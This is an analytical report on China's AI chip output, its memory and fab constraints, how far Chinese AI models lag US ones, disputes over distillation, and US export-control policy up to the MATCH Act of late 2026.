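Other Chinese sources of HBM are smaller or unconfirmed. Since early 2024, the chipmaker XMC has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month, but it is not confirmed to be producing HBM. Huawei designs its own memory but does not say who makes it. Tom's Hardware describes the memory on a 950PR card as HBM, while Epoch AI infers from the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph that the memory is closer to LPDDR, the type used in phones.

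### How many AI chips China makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

- 750,000 950PRs with memory other than HBM
- 430,000 910Cs with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or that smugglers supplied in 2025
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 950DTs with HBM smuggled in 2026

It then converted these chips into H100-equivalents, mostly by dividing their 8-bit speed by that of the H100. Huawei's total is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power, or 6 per cent at the upper end of the uncertainty. The smuggling figure is speculative, because Epoch AI derived it from unusual jumps in the revenue of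 two Samsung distributors.

Other estimates measure different things:

| Source | What it measures | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents | Adds up the chips that each memory source can support |
| Epoch AI | Output with Chinese HBM only | About 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028 | Converts wafers into working HBM, then into chips |
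| SemiAnalysis | Logic dies SMIC could make for Ascend | Tens of millions a year | Assigns all of SMIC's advanced capacity to Ascend |
| Institute for Progress | All AI computing power available to China | 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 8.8 million in 2027 | Adds Chinese chips, imports, smuggling and foreign cloud services |

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports the figures from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They cover the computing power China can use, while Epoch AI's figures cover what Huawei makes in a year. The institute expects US-designed chips to supply about 65 per cent of the 2027 total.

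The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. This looks exaggerated for Huawei's total production, since a hundred times Epoch AI's 2026 estimate would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia is expected to produce this year. The claim is closer to correct if only Huawei's chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are counted, because Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia outproduces Huawei by nearly 200 to 1 on that measure.

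Counting in H100-equivalents also somewhat overstates Huawei's usable computing power, because its software is less mature than Nvidia's and leaves more of each chip's capacity unused. But it understates how well Huawei's chips do work that depends mainly on moving data. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its 2026 output would be 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's by memory bandwidth, almost three times the figure for computing power.

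### Is memory or logic the limit?

Huawei has acknowledged that it cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*. Analysts disagree about which part limits its production.

In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) identify SMIC's limited advanced capacity as the immediate constraint. The Chinese business report *华为43%，寒武11%*, from 钛媒体, puts Huawei's share of that capacity in 2026 at 43 per cent and Cambricon's at 11 per cent, which leaves less than half for everyone else.

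An earlier forecast by SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. Huawei's 43 per cent would be about 26,000. A wafer has room for roughly 140 of the 950's logic dies, and each accelerator needs two. At a 40 per cent yield, the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's estimate would need:

1,070,000 × 2 / (140 × 0.4) = 38,000 wafers a year, or 3,200 a month

If SMIC also made the dies for all the 910Cs, at the 22 per cent yield in the earlier table, the total would be about 7,000 wafers a month, less than a third of Huawei's share. Even at a 10 per cent yield, the 950 alone would need only about 13,000 wafers a month.

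This calculation leaves out packaging losses and Huawei's phone chips, which it sells in the tens of millions. SMIC may also have much less capacity on N+3 than on its older processes. Even so, the margin is wide enough to suggest that Huawei could make many more logic dies than it has good memory for.

Huawei's choices also suggest that good HBM is scarce. It designed half of this year's chips around slower memory. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has also raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, citing a shortage of components. Reuters' sources say that Chinese AI chipmakers in general have struggled to get enough advanced memory to raise output.

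Memory probably limits Ascend production now, while access to SMIC may be the greater problem for smaller designers. Memory could become less of a constraint as CXMT expands. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable HBM to shrink from 73 times Huawei's Chinese supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. If Huawei then paired more computing power with each gigabyte of memory, it would need more wafers from SMIC.

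Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, thinks supplies of AI-related memory may roughly match demand after mid-2028, while computing chips may remain scarce. Ahmad and Wagner write that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong at the government's direction, which could add capacity outside SMIC's fabs.

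### Can Chinese fabs shrink further?

David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the machines they have. The optics do allow some further shrinking, since quadruple patterning can in principle reach a pitch of 19 nm and the finest wiring in N+3 is at 32.5 nm. CXMT's G5 is also a recent example of shrinking without EUV, if its stated dimensions are correct.

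Ahmad and Wagner outline two theoretical successors to SMIC's N+3 process. N+4 would use shorter circuit cells and closer gates to reach 138 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N5. It would need quadruple patterning for at least one more wiring layer, and Ahmad and Wagner expect the move to N+4 to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. N+5 would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer and reach 164 million transistors per square millimetre.

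Dai's claim is therefore too strong about what is physically possible, but he is right that returns are diminishing. Each step adds exposures and leaves less room for error, and competitors are also advancing. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, already has 224 million transistors per square millimetre. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a roughly twofold lead in density through 2030.

Huawei instead stacks logic dies, a method it calls LogicFolding. It splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face with very fine copper connections, so signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one. The first product to use this method is the Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip of October 2026. 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese report on the first photographs of the chip's interior, describes two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, one for logic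 and one for memory cells and cache.

Huawei reports a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the previous chip. It counts the transistors in both dies but the area of only one, so the increase does not mean that SMIC has made smaller transistors. Huawei also reports that the main processor cores use 41 per cent less power for the same performance.

The chip may be less novel than its name suggests. Its lower die holds mostly cache and input/output circuits, according to a teardown covered in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026). AMD already stacks cache on its processors. Bernstein still called the chip an underrated breakthrough and estimated that it cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three.

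Scaling this up to an accelerator will be difficult because both dies in a stack must work. In Epoch AI's example, 70 per cent of phone dies work, so about half of two-die stacks would. At the same defect density, only about 1 per cent of stacks made from 800 mm² dies would work. An accelerator also produces far more heat than a phone chip. Epoch AI does not expect a folded Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack much denser dies.

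Until then, Huawei has to rely mainly on packaging, putting more or larger dies into each accelerator. It has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and says it will be twice as fast as the 950DT. But the new chip will carry 288 gigabytes of memory, twice as much as the largest 950DT, so a given supply of HBM will be enough for fewer chips.

Huawei also compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 accelerators, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei designed the newer Atlas 950 to link up to 8,192. At that size, its peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic would match about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 17 racks. The version Huawei showed in July 2026 had 1,024 accelerators. The company says the Atlas 950 is already in large-scale commercial use, but has not said how large those installations are.

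Data passing between distant chips in such a cluster crosses several shared links, so performance depends on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between nearby chips. Epoch AI considers these systems Huawei's most competitive area, but notes that Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge them. DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers, and leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips. Huawei expects many of these developers to start training on the 950DT in 2027.

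Clusters can make better use of the chips Huawei has, but they also increase the number it needs. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one data centre in Inner Mongolia, half as many as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

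## How advances in Chinese AI models affect export policy

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model good and cheap enough to make investors doubt that AI would need as many chips as they had expected. American officials, lawmakers and chip companies have since disagreed about whether Chinese progress shows that export controls have failed or that they work and need tightening. Strong Chinese models have added to the pressure for tighter rules, but trade talks, lobbying and a scandal at Nvidia better explain the timing of rule changes.

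### DeepSeek's R1 and the fall in chip shares

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which it had trained on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 counted 2.788 million chip-hours and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, which gives the cost that made headlines:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.6 million

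DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at another $294,000. Both sums cover only the final training, not earlier experiments, salaries or the purchase of the chips. The H800 was an American product, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips. Nvidia could sell it to China until October 2023. R1 was therefore evidence of what a Chinese company could do with Nvidia chips, not with Chinese ones.

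DeepSeek did train R1 efficiently, though. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a fifth as many as GPT-4. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released a month later, took nearly 90 times as many as R1.

On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and ASML's about 7 per cent. Investors reasoned that if each model needed fewer chips, chipmakers would need fewer scanners. But cheaper models attract more users, so total demand for computing can still rise. Reasoning models also use more computation per answer than older models because they write many intermediate steps. Developers with far more chips than DeepSeek could use the same techniques to train larger models.

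ASML's sales rose in 2025 and 2026, mainly because of spending by American cloud companies and AI developers, who did not cut back after R1.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot AI, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), DeepSeek and Alibaba. Their models' rankings can change within weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

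Some estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models are in months and others are in test scores. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, estimates the gap in months by matching Chinese models with earlier American ones, as in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI makes a similar comparison using an index that combines many tests. The score comparisons come from Stanford's AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), from a Bloomberg Intelligence note in The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), and from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis's August scores are in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and its November scores are in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

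| Measure | Chinese model | Gap to US models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, since 2023 | Best at each date | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Stanford AI Index, April 2026 | Best model | 2.7% |
| LiveBench, October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% |
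| Artificial Analysis, August 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 | 60 points against 63 |
| Artificial Analysis, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 points against 65 |

The small percentage gaps are compatible with a lag of half a year because every good model scores close to the maximum on easy tests, so large differences in ability hardly show. In CAISI's results for GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 92.9 per cent. On PortBench, a private test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1 per cent.

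Another weakness of public tests is that their questions can end up in a model's training data. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that developers could not have seen. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the result, and it tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which may have raised their scores above what the public can get. But Epoch AI, which is independent, finds a similar lag.

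Artificial Analysis's measured gap between American and Chinese models grew from 3 points to 18, which overstates how much changed in the autumn. The firm added tests on which Chinese models do worse, and American companies released stronger models in the meantime. Tom's Hardware projects that the Chinese lag could reach nine months, but the best current estimate is still six to eight months.

DeepSeek has gone furthest in moving to Huawei's Ascend chips. It is converting its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Running a finished model on Ascend chips is easier than training one on them, and leading Chinese developers still train mainly on Nvidia chips. A strong Chinese model is therefore weak evidence about Chinese chipmaking unless its developer has shown which chips it was trained on.

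### Have the controls failed?

Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thinks recent Chinese progress casts doubt on whether the United States can keep its lead in AI. He attributes this progress to growing expertise and researchers' skill at fitting models to domestic hardware. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) also reports efficiency as an explanation for the narrowing gap. If developers can make up for missing chips with better engineering, export controls mainly reduce Western companies' sales.

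Nvidia and the American chip designer AMD argue that broad restrictions could speed up China's development of its own chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Both companies would profit from looser rules, but the argument doesn't depend on their motives, because a Chinese developer that cannot buy from Nvidia has a reason to help Huawei improve its software.

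Chinese developers have kept using American chips. DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, and others rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded about a week before R1's release, Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He estimated that Malaysia had added about 3 GW of data centres in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. The models of 2025 and 2026 show that the chip controls had large gaps, but they do not show what Chinese developers could have done without American chips.

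They are even weaker evidence against controls on machines, because SMIC still has no EUV and Huawei's output is tiny beside Nvidia's.

The size of the gap between Chinese and US models does not show how well the controls work either, because nobody can observe how long the lag would have been without them. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese developers should have caught up if the controls had failed completely, or fallen further behind if the controls were very effective, but the index shows neither.

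### Evidence that developers are short of computing power

The best evidence that export controls matter comes from Chinese developers. Moonshot rents most of its training capacity abroad and usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all access to this foreign capacity, according to Reuters' sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published by The Business Times. One source said the computing capacity available in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to mid-2027.

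A longer interval between model releases increases a developer's average lag, even if each new model is as good as planned. If a developer is six months behind when it releases a model and falls another month behind every month until the next one, its average lag is nine months with releases every six months and 12 months with yearly releases.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, with about 3 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). A source told Reuters that new limits on overseas computing could delay it into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and which the company says performs like models three or four times as large. Developers may adapt to a chip shortage by making smaller models perform better, but they would probably get even better results with more chips.

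China's shortage of computing power began before the latest rules. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Some of the difference is because the Chinese companies are smaller and have less money to spend. But Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, identifies the supply of advanced chips and memory as China's main constraint. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's plentiful electricity does not make up for this, because electricity is useful for AI only if there are chips to run.

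Controls on chipmaking machines limit the domestic supply of chips that Chinese developers would need if they lost access to Nvidia. If SMIC and CXMT could produce good accelerators and memory in large quantities, Moonshot could replace its foreign data centres with Chinese ones.

### Distillation

Many American officials attribute Chinese progress to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on useful answers collected from a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents about the practice for NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

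Distillation is not illegal, and developers everywhere use it. The dispute is about distilling models whose owners forbid it. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai.

The accusations date back to R1. Just Security reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April 2026 memo in which Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made that accusation. Officials from the two countries discussed the issue in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as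 a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific promises.

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of words that models process) since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also alleged that developers bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams and sent requests by several routes to get around restrictions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the agencies called distillation the core of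 these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless, that American companies use the same technique, and that the United States wanted a monopoly in AI. It threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The state-run newspaper Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had published no evidence.

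Large-scale distillation almost certainly happened, since American companies have reported it repeatedly and Chinese researchers describe smaller examples in their own papers. It is less clear how much it helped narrow the gap between Chinese and American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, listing it alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's performance to changes in the model's architecture.

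If distillation was the main reason for China's progress, the gap between American and Chinese models should widen as American companies' new defences block it. Reuters' sources say that safeguards have slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, and that Moonshot now distils models from Google and Meta instead. But the overseas computing rules came into force at almost the same time, so a wider gap in 2027 could have either cause.

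Distillation weakens one argument for equipment controls, because limits on scanners cannot stop a developer from copying a skill from a stronger model through a subscription. The rest of the case for controls still holds, because distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and a company that serves millions of users needs chips however it trained its model. A developer that relies on distillation also has to wait for someone else to build the stronger model first. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese developers "can never get ahead of us" that way, but he overlooked that they could combine distillation with their own research.

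### Reversals on Nvidia's H20 and H200

American policy on AI chips has changed direction several times since R1. Nvidia designed the H20 for China and gave it much less arithmetic power than the H100 to stay within the export limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, citing the risk that the chip could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It reversed course in July. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets, and in August President Trump said that the government would take 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales.

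In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 in 8-bit arithmetic, in return for 25 per cent. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security added conditions, including third-party review and a limit tied to Nvidia's sales in the United States, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). (Newsmax applies the 15 per cent share to the H200 as well, but the chip in question that August was the H20.)

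Between December and May, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,868 advanced AI chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies, according to congressional records cited in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). If all the approved chips had been H200s and had reached China, they would have supplied about as much computing power as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire 2026 output. Deliveries were probably lower, since some approved chips may not have been shipped. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped selling the H200 to China.

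### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Anyone supplying advanced AI chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know that it gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

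2,000 × 8 = 16,000

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 chips

The limit applies to linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a cluster over several buildings. It also covers chips already installed, so a data centre needs permission to start renting them to a Chinese company above the limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a licence. The bureau will decide applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the rule is not a complete ban.

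Under the limit, a Chinese company can still rent enough computing power for research or a modest model, but not for a new flagship. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported, 750 H100s could repeat the training run of its V3 model in about five months (2.788 million GPU-hours / 750 = 155 days). A run the size of Grok 3's, which took about 100 times as much computation, would last more than 40 years on the same chips.

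The bureau also began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Holland & Knight adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries, and Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

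### What Congress wants to add

As introduced in the House, the AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain export licences, and Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The president can veto a joint resolution, so Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he was determined to allow. The notice would at least make such sales public before they happened.

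The Chip Security Act is aimed at smuggling. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports it, says any chip leaving the United States should carry a tag showing which country it goes to.

Congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs have agreed to attach both bills, along with the MATCH Act, to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last to agree, Senator Tim Scott, did so on 3 December. As of 5 December, Congress had not yet passed the final defence bill.

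### Did the models change the policy?

The table lists notable Chinese models alongside policy decisions made at about the same time. A model did not necessarily cause the decision in its row.

| Date | Chinese model | US policy step | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, published a week before R1 | Prevent diversion and keep leading AI systems in trusted countries |
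| April 2025 | None | Licence requirement for the H20 | Possible use in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025 | Updated R1 | Diffusion Rule dropped, with a warning against using Ascend chips | The rule would burden American companies; Ascend chips may breach US controls |
| July–August 2025 | Kimi K2 | H20 sales allowed again | Rare-earths deal |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Affiliates Rule suspended | Trade truce |
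| December 2025–January 2026 | DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 | H200 sales allowed | Protect security without giving up the market to Chinese rivals |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 preview | White House memo on distillation | Theft of American AI secrets |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | AI Overwatch Act added to the Senate's defence bill | Congressional oversight of chip exports |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Joint advisory on distillation | Chinese companies extracting American models' capabilities |
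| November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | Rule on overseas data centres | Stop companies getting around chip controls by renting |
| December 2026 | None | Three bills cleared for the defence bill | Stop China from buying or making advanced chips |

The main American and Dutch controls date from 2022 and 2023, long before R1, so model releases cannot explain why the policy began. The models have most clearly affected policy on distillation. The White House memo and the joint advisory both respond directly to how Chinese developers train their models, but neither changed who may buy chips or lithography scanners.

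R1 probably contributed to the H20 restriction. Within two weeks of R1's release, the leaders of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party asked the White House to consider restricting the H20. Chinese models kept improving, yet the administration lifted the restriction three months after imposing it and then allowed sales of a much stronger chip. Officials could also use this progress to argue for sales, saying that American companies should not leave the market to Huawei.

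Trade talks explain the loosening better. Both the H20 reversal and the suspension of the Affiliates Rule were part of bargains over rare earths. Swanson (2025), in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, attributes the suspension to the negotiations and mentions no change in the security case. But diplomacy did not always prevent new controls. The bureau released the data-centre rule two days before Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping were due to meet at a summit in Shenzhen.

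Lobbying has had mixed results. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for AI chips, but negotiators removed it from the defence bill after Nvidia and the White House opposed it. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to get restrictions removed again, but this time the three bills survived with few changes.

By then Nvidia had lost political support. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after admitting to extramarital affairs, and returned 11 days later. US intelligence reportedly suspects one of the women of spying for China, and her Singapore company, Megaspeed, was under investigation for export violations. Beijing calls the espionage allegations unfounded. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that senators from both parties cited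 the affair in calling for the bills, and also links the new momentum to the Democrats' midterm victory.

The scandal most likely made existing proposals harder to block. A House committee had approved AI Overwatch by 42 votes to 2 in January, and the Senate's defence bill already contained all three measures. The bureau released the data-centre rule within days of Huang's resignation, but the concern behind it was older. Analysts had discussed the rental loophole in January 2025, and that May the bureau warned data centres that training models for Chinese companies could break the rules in some cases, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes.

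Better measurements of the gap might not change policy much, because nobody Qian asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough. Without an agreed target, supporters of controls can cite a narrow gap as a reason to tighten them before China catches up, or a wide gap as evidence that they work and should continue. Model releases then affect how urgent the issue seems, while the direction of policy depends on who has influence at the time.

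### From models to wafers and scanners

When a developer moves a model from Nvidia to Huawei chips, it shifts demand for wafers from TSMC to SMIC and needs many more chips. Based on the specifications in Tom's Hardware, one Nvidia Rubin accelerator does 18 to 25 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950DT and moves data about five times as fast. Replacing one Rubin could take from 5 to 25 Ascends, depending on the work.

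DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia, with its 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, gives a sense of scale. With two logic dies per accelerator, 140 dies on a wafer and a 40 per cent yield, as before, it needs:

160,000 × 2 / (140 × 0.4) = 5,700 wafers

If each wafer needs 110 immersion exposures, as in the earlier multi-patterning example, and a scanner runs 90 per cent of the time at half of its rated 275 wafers an hour, one immersion machine could print all the logic for the data centre in about seven months. Chinese fabs have at least 340 immersion machines. At the same rates, all of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2026 would occupy about nine machines for a year, and SMIC's entire advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month would occupy about 73.

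AI logic therefore accounts for only a small part of China's current demand for immersion machines. Memory needs more wafers than logic, and CXMT's low HBM yields increase the number further. Demand could grow quickly. If Huawei made ten times as many accelerators with the same yield, it would need around 85 machines for the logic alone, more than the lower estimate of 70 that ASML sold to China in 2025. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training, and the data-centre rule gives other developers a reason to do the same.

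### Would selling more AI chips weaken the case for controlling machines?

Nvidia's argument implies that chip sales could partly replace machine controls. If Chinese developers could buy good American chips, they would order fewer from Huawei, which would then earn less and get less feedback from users. SMIC would need fewer wafers and scanners.

Nvidia sales to China would take business from Huawei only if Huawei were short of customers. Huawei currently cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so most Nvidia sales would add to China's computing power without reducing orders at SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips. Beijing also has its own reasons for wanting self-sufficiency, and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip even after Washington had allowed its sale.

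American chip sales to China make machine controls less effective in the short run. By the estimates given earlier, Huawei's output is about a fifth of the AI computing power available to China in 2026. If stricter machine controls halved that output, China would lose roughly a tenth of its total, and a smaller share if it could buy more American chips. Large chip sales would also make it harder for Washington to ask the Netherlands and Japan to give up equipment sales while Nvidia profits.

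But a scanner can produce chips for years. On the assumptions above, one immersion machine could print the logic for about 275,000 Ascend 950s a year, with as much arithmetic power as about 140,000 H100s. Six or seven machines could match the arithmetic power of the 879,868 approved chips every year. In practice, a shortage of HBM would keep output far below that, but each scanner becomes more valuable to China's AI developers as CXMT expands HBM production.

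A government could therefore sell chips and withhold machines without contradicting itself. If relations worsened, it could stop selling chips, but it could not take back a scanner, only cut off its parts and servicing. This strategy depends on China remaining unable to make enough good chips of its own, which makes controls on the machines more important. Warren rejects the strategy and wants to stop sales of both chips and machines, because a ban on chips alone would increase demand for Chinese chips. Both positions give the United States a reason to restrict the machines.

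## What the MATCH Act would change and why allies object

The MATCH Act would require the US government to ask its allies to match its controls on chipmaking equipment, and to impose American rules on the exports of any ally that did not. ASML would lose almost all its remaining sales of immersion machines to Chinese-owned fabs and would need permission for much of its servicing. Congressional leaders have agreed to include the bill in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, but as of 5 December 2026 they had not published the final text.

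Two earlier versions are public: the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which replaced the original House bill in April, and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). They work in much the same way, but the House version gives allies more time and is less strict about servicing.

### Which machines and fabs the bill covers

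The House version targets "key chokepoint" equipment. A tool or component qualifies if US officials find that no "country of concern" makes it in high volume and to a standard comparable with the market leader's. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the State Department could add others. A tool that China already makes well and in high volume would not qualify, since banning it would achieve little.

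Some equipment, including every immersion scanner, is on the list regardless of what the officials find. The House version refers to an entry in the US control list, without using the words "immersion DUV". The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that entry for machines such as the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. The bill drops the entry's condition on how accurately a machine aligns layers, which leaves only the test of whether a scanner can resolve 45 nm or less, calculated with k1 at its limit of 0.25. No dry machine using 193 nm light can meet this test, because even an NA of 1, the theoretical maximum in air, gives 48 nm. An immersion machine reaches 36 nm. The bill would therefore also cover immersion models older than the NXT:1970i.

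The Senate version names immersion DUV machines and several tools for other chipmaking steps, including those that make the vertical connections in HBM.

Both versions also designate particular fabs, and the controls there go far beyond scanners. The House version designates three groups:

- fabs in a country of concern that make advanced chips
- facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC
- facilities of any Chinese company that makes chipmaking equipment

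The MATCH Act identifies SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by referring to an earlier defence act, and would cover them only if US end-use or end-user controls already applied on 1 January 2026. The wording leaves unclear whether this condition applies to the company as a whole or to each fab. If it applies to the company, the bill would cover all of SMIC's fabs, including those that make only mature chips.

The Senate version adds Huawei, Hua Hong, their affiliates, and any company that has a joint venture or research agreement with a designated company. Read literally, that could include a European chipmaker's plant because the chipmaker does joint research with Huawei.

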